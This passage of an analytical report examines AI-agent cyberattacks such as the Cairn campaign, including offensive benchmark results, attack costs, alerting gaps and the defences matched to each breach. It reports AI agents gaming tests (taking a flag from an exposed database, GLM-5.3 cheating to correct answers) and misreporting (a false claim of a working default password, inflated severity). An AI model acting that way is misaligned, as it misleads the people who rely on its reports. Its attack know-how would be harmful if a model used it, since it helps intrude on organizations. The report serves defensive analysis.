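The test costs were also in the same range as the average of $25 per scan that Gambit's attacker paid. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, $46 with GLM 5.2, and roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

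Low prices make repeated attempts worthwhile. Three of the nine labs that Wiz's agents solved had success rates of only 30% to 60% per run. With a 30% chance each time, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a study of penetration-testing agents under more realistic conditions, no setup reported all the known flaws in a single run. However, some setups accumulated so many false reports that more runs might be impractical.

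According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, each tenfold increase in computing improved results by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off at the budgets AISI tested. A model may therefore get further in a 50-hour operation than it did in a test with a fixed limit.

### False claims of success

A test with flags gives a model no credit for falsely reporting a break-in. ARTEMIS had no flags to find on the university's network, and it once reported that a default password had worked when the website had only sent it back to the login page. It made this mistake despite having a separate component for checking findings, which Cairn appears to lack.

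If each of the 10 breaches that Unit 42 counted rested on one unchecked claim, about eight would be real at the rate for ARTEMIS's better version, and five or six at the rate for the cheaper one. The records are probably more reliable than this suggests, because several claims about one organization make it more likely that at least one is true, and Unit 42 may have confirmed some of the breaches in other ways.

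Flags aren't perfect proof either. One of Wiz's agents gave up on the website and took the flag from a database the researchers had accidentally left within its reach. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar behaviour in GLM 5.2's successor. Such shortcuts make test scores less reliable, but a real attacker could use any route that works.

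### Defended networks

The tests are least informative about organizations that watch their networks and respond. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At the university, the IT staff knew about the study and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. Both conditions favour the agents, so these results don't conflict with the long, unsuccessful attempts that Amazon found in the field.

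AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model had its safeguards switched off, faced no security team, and got a head start from a setup error. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in separate tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

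The models in the Cairn campaign were far below this level. GLM 5.3 did better than GLM 5.2 and completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM 5.3. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for the previous generation. If the gap stays that small, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

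AISI also tested agents against working defences, on a copy of its own cloud research platform. The agents began with an ordinary researcher's access, so the exercise didn't test whether they could get in from outside. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how one model linked five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150. The models also overstated how serious many of their findings were, and experienced engineers had to sort through them.

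A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. Such a system should detect password spraying, which the attackers used at the standards body, at least as easily.

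## The recommended defences and how they fit the breaches

### Unit 42's advice

Zorz reports that Unit 42 believes three familiar measures still work: identity hygiene, a smaller attack surface and patching. Identity hygiene means controlling who can log in, for example by requiring strong passwords and promptly removing unused accounts. An attack surface is everything an outsider can reach, so an organization shrinks it by taking systems off the public internet or putting them behind a login. Patching means installing the fixes that software makers publish.

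None of this requires a product from Palo Alto Networks. Closing an unused sign-up page or changing a default password takes only some staff time. The products and services that Unit 42 lists beside its report include web filtering, threat detection and paid incident response. They may well be useful, but the campaign isn't evidence either way, because nobody appears to have reported which security products the breached organizations used.

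Unit 42 has also taken a more pessimistic position. CyberScoop quotes Rubin, a Unit 42 executive, as saying that existing defences "weren't necessarily built for or prepared for these machine-speed attacks". The two positions are compatible, since a measure can work and still leave gaps, but the more pessimistic one gives customers more reason to buy new products.

Investigators often also publish technical indicators so that other organizations can search their logs for them. The obvious one here would be the address of the Hong Kong server. It could help an organization find out whether the attackers had connected to its systems in August or September, but it would offer little protection against later attacks because the attackers can rent another server.

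### Controls matched to the four breaches

The table pairs each described breach with the control most likely to have stopped it. The pairings are inferences from short public descriptions, not findings by Unit 42. The standards body has three rows because the attackers used several weaknesses there.

| Breach | What let the attackers in | Control most likely to have stopped it | How firm the match is |
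|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body, user accounts | Common passwords | Multi-factor authentication | Firm, if it covered every account |
| Standards body, ballot document | Cloud storage that accepted files without a login | Authentication on the storage | Firm |
| Standards body, customer logins | Flaws that let them log in as any customer | Server-side permission checks | Tentative, since the flaws aren't described |
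| Teachers' union | A bypass in account creation | A server-side check before the site issues a session | Fairly firm |
| Semiconductor company | A guessed credential for a production system | Multi-factor authentication, or a long random key | Depends on whether a person or a program used the credential |
| Defence-policy programme | An open registration endpoint | Closed registration, or approval of each new user | Depends on how the endpoint leaked the records |

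Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key. A server-side check runs on the organization's own machine each time somebody makes a request. Some websites instead only hide a forbidden button in the user's browser, which doesn't stop anyone who sends the request directly.

MFA would not have protected the teachers' union, because the attackers there produced valid sessions. A site issues a session after login, so they bypassed the step where MFA applies. At the semiconductor company, the credential may have belonged to a program, which can't read a code off a phone. In that case, the company would have needed a key too long to guess. Either way, tighter permissions might have limited the damage even after a correct guess, because an account without administrator rights could not normally have created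 new administrators.

Closing registration would have protected the defence-policy programme if the problem was that any new user could see the other users. If the endpoint returned records to anyone who requested them, the programme needed a permission check instead.

The table leaves out patching because none of the four described breaches clearly depended on a known flaw in third-party software. No vendor will issue a patch for a mistake in a union's sign-up page, so someone has to find and correct it. Readers could easily take "patch promptly" as advice about third-party software only.

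An organization could look for such mistakes with the same kind of agents the attackers used. These agents did well on similar flaws in Wiz's labs, and Gambit's attacker paid about $25 per scan, which even a small charity could afford. The organization would still need a person to weed out false reports and repair the site, which would probably cost more than the scans.

### What a lockout stops

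The failed password attack on a university in Amazon's case gives enough numbers to test one common control. According to Greig, the agents tried more than 30,000 combinations on 80 usernames over more than six hours. Taking the round figures, that is

- 30,000 ÷ 80 = 375 attempts per account
- 30,000 ÷ 360 minutes = about 83 attempts a minute.

If the university had locked each account after 10 failures until an administrator reopened it, the agents could have made at most 80 × 10 = 800 attempts, under 3% of the number they made.

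Many systems reopen a locked account automatically, so the agents could keep trying. With a 15-minute lock, they would get about 24 rounds in six hours, or 240 attempts per account and 19,200 in all, which is 64% of the original number. A one-hour lock would allow six rounds and 4,800 attempts. An agent can wait out repeated locks, though a person might give up after the second. Permanent locks are stricter, but they let an outsider shut 80 people out of their accounts by entering random text.

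Password spraying gets around all of these limits. An attacker might try three common passwords on each of 2,000 accounts. No account would have more than three failed logins, so a limit of 10 would never apply. If one account in a hundred uses one of those passwords, the attacker gets 20 valid logins. Spread over two days, the 6,000 attempts come to about two a minute, which could easily go unnoticed on a busy login page.

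MFA is the better defence because it still protects the account after an attacker guesses the password. Refusing common passwords when users choose them would also help, since spraying depends on them. But MFA has to cover every login method. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA tells organizations to eliminate legacy authentication methods at the same time. These older methods often accept a password alone, so an attacker can use one that is still running to bypass MFA on the main login page.

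### Official alerts

In mid-November, the FBI issued an alert on Artex, the framework behind CrowdStrike's case. The FBI warned that Artex could turn any large language model into a hacking tool that automates an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft, according to Greig. On 1 December, the FBI added a six-step programme called Countershift, which FBI director Kash Patel presented as a way to help organizations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

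CISA's alert of 30 November names Cairn and includes Unit 42's three measures. It also recommends giving each account only the permissions it needs and dividing networks into segments, so that an intruder is contained. To help organizations detect intruders, it recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and storing logs on a separate system where an intruder can't alter them. CISA also wants organizations to rehearse their response, including to attacks that abuse an API's permissions, which are similar to what happened at several of the Cairn victims.

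CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Without that number, or a count for each framework, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem is Cairn.

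Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which used a new kind of weakness. The NCSC's main worry is that agents can find in minutes oversights that used to stay hidden for years, such as an exposed API or an old key. This fits the Cairn breaches well, since the standards body's writable storage may have been open for a long time before an agent tried it.

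### Whether familiar measures are too slow

Critics of this advice can point to Amazon's case, where the agents worked on one target for 16 hours without a break and exploited an unknown flaw on another in about 11 minutes. Moses argues that such an agent finishes "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert". TECH+'s *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that Amazon therefore urges companies to automate their response.

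The objection is strong in the case of patching. The maintainers of MONAI Label, the medical imaging program, corrected its source code almost six weeks after the attack. Until then the university had no fix to install. Constantin reports that CISA later gave US federal agencies until 26 November to deal with the flaw. Five days before that deadline, The Hacker News could find no corrected release. (TECH+ described a corrected version as available on 25 November, but this may refer only to the source code.) In such cases, CISA generally advises taking the system offline or protecting it in some other way.

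The objection applies much less to reducing the attack surface, which works equally well however fast the attacker is. If the university had turned on MONAI Label's optional login, or kept the program off the public internet, the agents probably couldn't have reached the flaw, and it wouldn't have mattered that nobody knew about it.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, takes this idea furthest with his proposal for "defensive minimalism", described in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), which means cutting what outsiders can reach down to the few things people need for their work. Roth argues that cheap agents can examine even an obscure organization's old APIs and forgotten web addresses with the close attention that scarce human experts kept for valuable targets. Minimalism makes systems less convenient to use, and a standards body can't close nearly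 as much as a factory can because it exists so that people from many companies can reach its documents.

Speed matters most after an attacker has got in. Roth says an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour. In Amazon's 16-hour attempt, the agents averaged about nine actions an hour. At that pace, they could take about nine more actions while a team spent an hour deciding, but at most one if the team acted within five minutes.

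Full automation would save those minutes but could also do damage. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, urged caution in September in *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacking agent gets a clear signal of success because its exploit either works or doesn't, but a defending agent often gets no such signal, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon concludes that for now a human has to weigh each action, and that organizations shouldn't wait for automated defence to protect them.

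Amazon and Chismon disagree less about particular actions than it seems. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one employee's account for an hour after 10 failed logins affects one person, and anyone on the help desk can reverse it, so a computer can safely do it alone. Disconnecting a hospital's records system without human approval is riskier, even if the alert is probably right.

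As a middle course, CISA advises organizations to decide in advance who may contain an attack and which tested actions that person may take without further permission. This keeps a human in charge and gets the hour of discussion done before an attack. But because the agents operate around the clock, someone must always be awake to respond, which is a real burden for a small organization.

### Evidence that the measures work

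The best field evidence for requiring a login comes from Unit 42's earlier Hermes case, in which logins kept the agent out of all three vulnerable systems it found. Amazon's case adds some support for decent passwords, since password guessing produced nothing there. Neither case shows how agents fare against MFA. The argument for MFA rests on how it works and on long experience with human attackers. That is good evidence, but it doesn't measure how well MFA stops attacks by agents.

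Careless handling of credentials has helped AI agents. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports in the article on Chismon that in most cases they got in through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

The NCSC makes the broadest claim, that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. Its opinion deserves weight because, as a national agency, it sees many incidents. But it is judging in hindsight. After a breach, investigators can nearly always name a control that would have stopped it. The organization had to get thousands of details right beforehand, without knowing which one would matter.

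The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) recommends an inventory of the network, MFA and patching as immediate steps. The NSA says it validated its measures against exploitation plans written by AI and vulnerabilities found by AI. This is encouraging, but it isn't a full test, because stopping a written plan is easier than stopping an agent that changes its plan when a step fails. The NSA also warns that its measures don't cover every possible attack.

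The evidence on detection is mixed. The NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, and a good alarm should catch 83 failed logins a minute. Yet in AISI's test on its own cloud platform, a basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's actions. The noise probably comes mostly from failed attempts. An agent that finds an open endpoint quickly may make only a few requests, each of which can look ordinary.

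Cairn may also be harder to recognize than other frameworks. Eyal Sela of Gambit told Greig that Cairn has no internal structure designed for cybersecurity, which makes its approach to a task less predictable. Defenders therefore can't rely on seeing the same steps in the same order. The NCSC warns that later frameworks may do more to hide.

All of this evidence comes from attacks using models about as capable as current open-weight ones. After OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sums up the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. These measures are familiar, but organizations would have much less time to carry them out. Many test patches before installing them, so patching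 within hours means accepting more of the accidents that Chismon worries about.

Unit 42 may have better evidence about these defences. The attackers targeted at least 19 organizations, nine of which had no known breach. If Unit 42 could find out which of the 19 used MFA or had closed their registration pages, it could compare the breached organizations with the other nine. The comparison would be small and imperfect, but it would involve the same attackers, tools and weeks.

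### Model providers, hosts and maintainers

Zhipu and DeepSeek could have closed the attackers' accounts only if the attackers rented the models directly from them. Some attackers buy access through illegal resellers instead, according to the NCSC. The developer then sees the reseller's account and may never learn who the customer was.

Companies that rent out access could ask for proof that a customer controls a target before allowing an agent to attack it. Search engines already verify website owners in a similar way, by asking them to put a code on the site. The check would take honest testers a few minutes. Determined attackers would move to their own hardware or a laxer provider, but that would cost them money, and these campaigns are possible largely because attempts are cheap.

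Hosting companies can shut down an attacker's server, though this may stop the attacker only until they rent another. Keeping a copy of the server for investigators could be more useful, because much of the evidence on Cairn comes from such machines. Hosts and cloud companies can also warn victims. After finding the open Cairn panel, Amazon worked with a government partner to notify the universities, and it contacted the maintainers of MONAI Label about the flaw.

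Developers of ordinary software can choose safer defaults. MONAI Label currently leaves each university to add a login requirement itself. If the software had required a login from the start, every university would have had that protection unless it chose to remove it. Cloud storage that refuses anonymous uploads unless the customer allows them would similarly protect organizations like the standards body.

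Less can be done about Cairn itself. GitHub could remove the project, but many other users already have copies, which the licence allows them to keep sharing. oritera could add a check that the user owns the target, but an attacker could delete it, and the attackers in this campaign were already running a modified copy. CISA's alert contains no recommendations for the people who publish such frameworks. The NCSC names five besides Artex and says that "different tools come and go", so if one were removed, attackers would probably switch to another.

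Always requiring a password for Cairn's control panel could hurt defenders, because Amazon and NorForge learned about their attackers from panels that had no password. But it would make legitimate testers safer, because strangers couldn't read about the weaknesses the testers had found.
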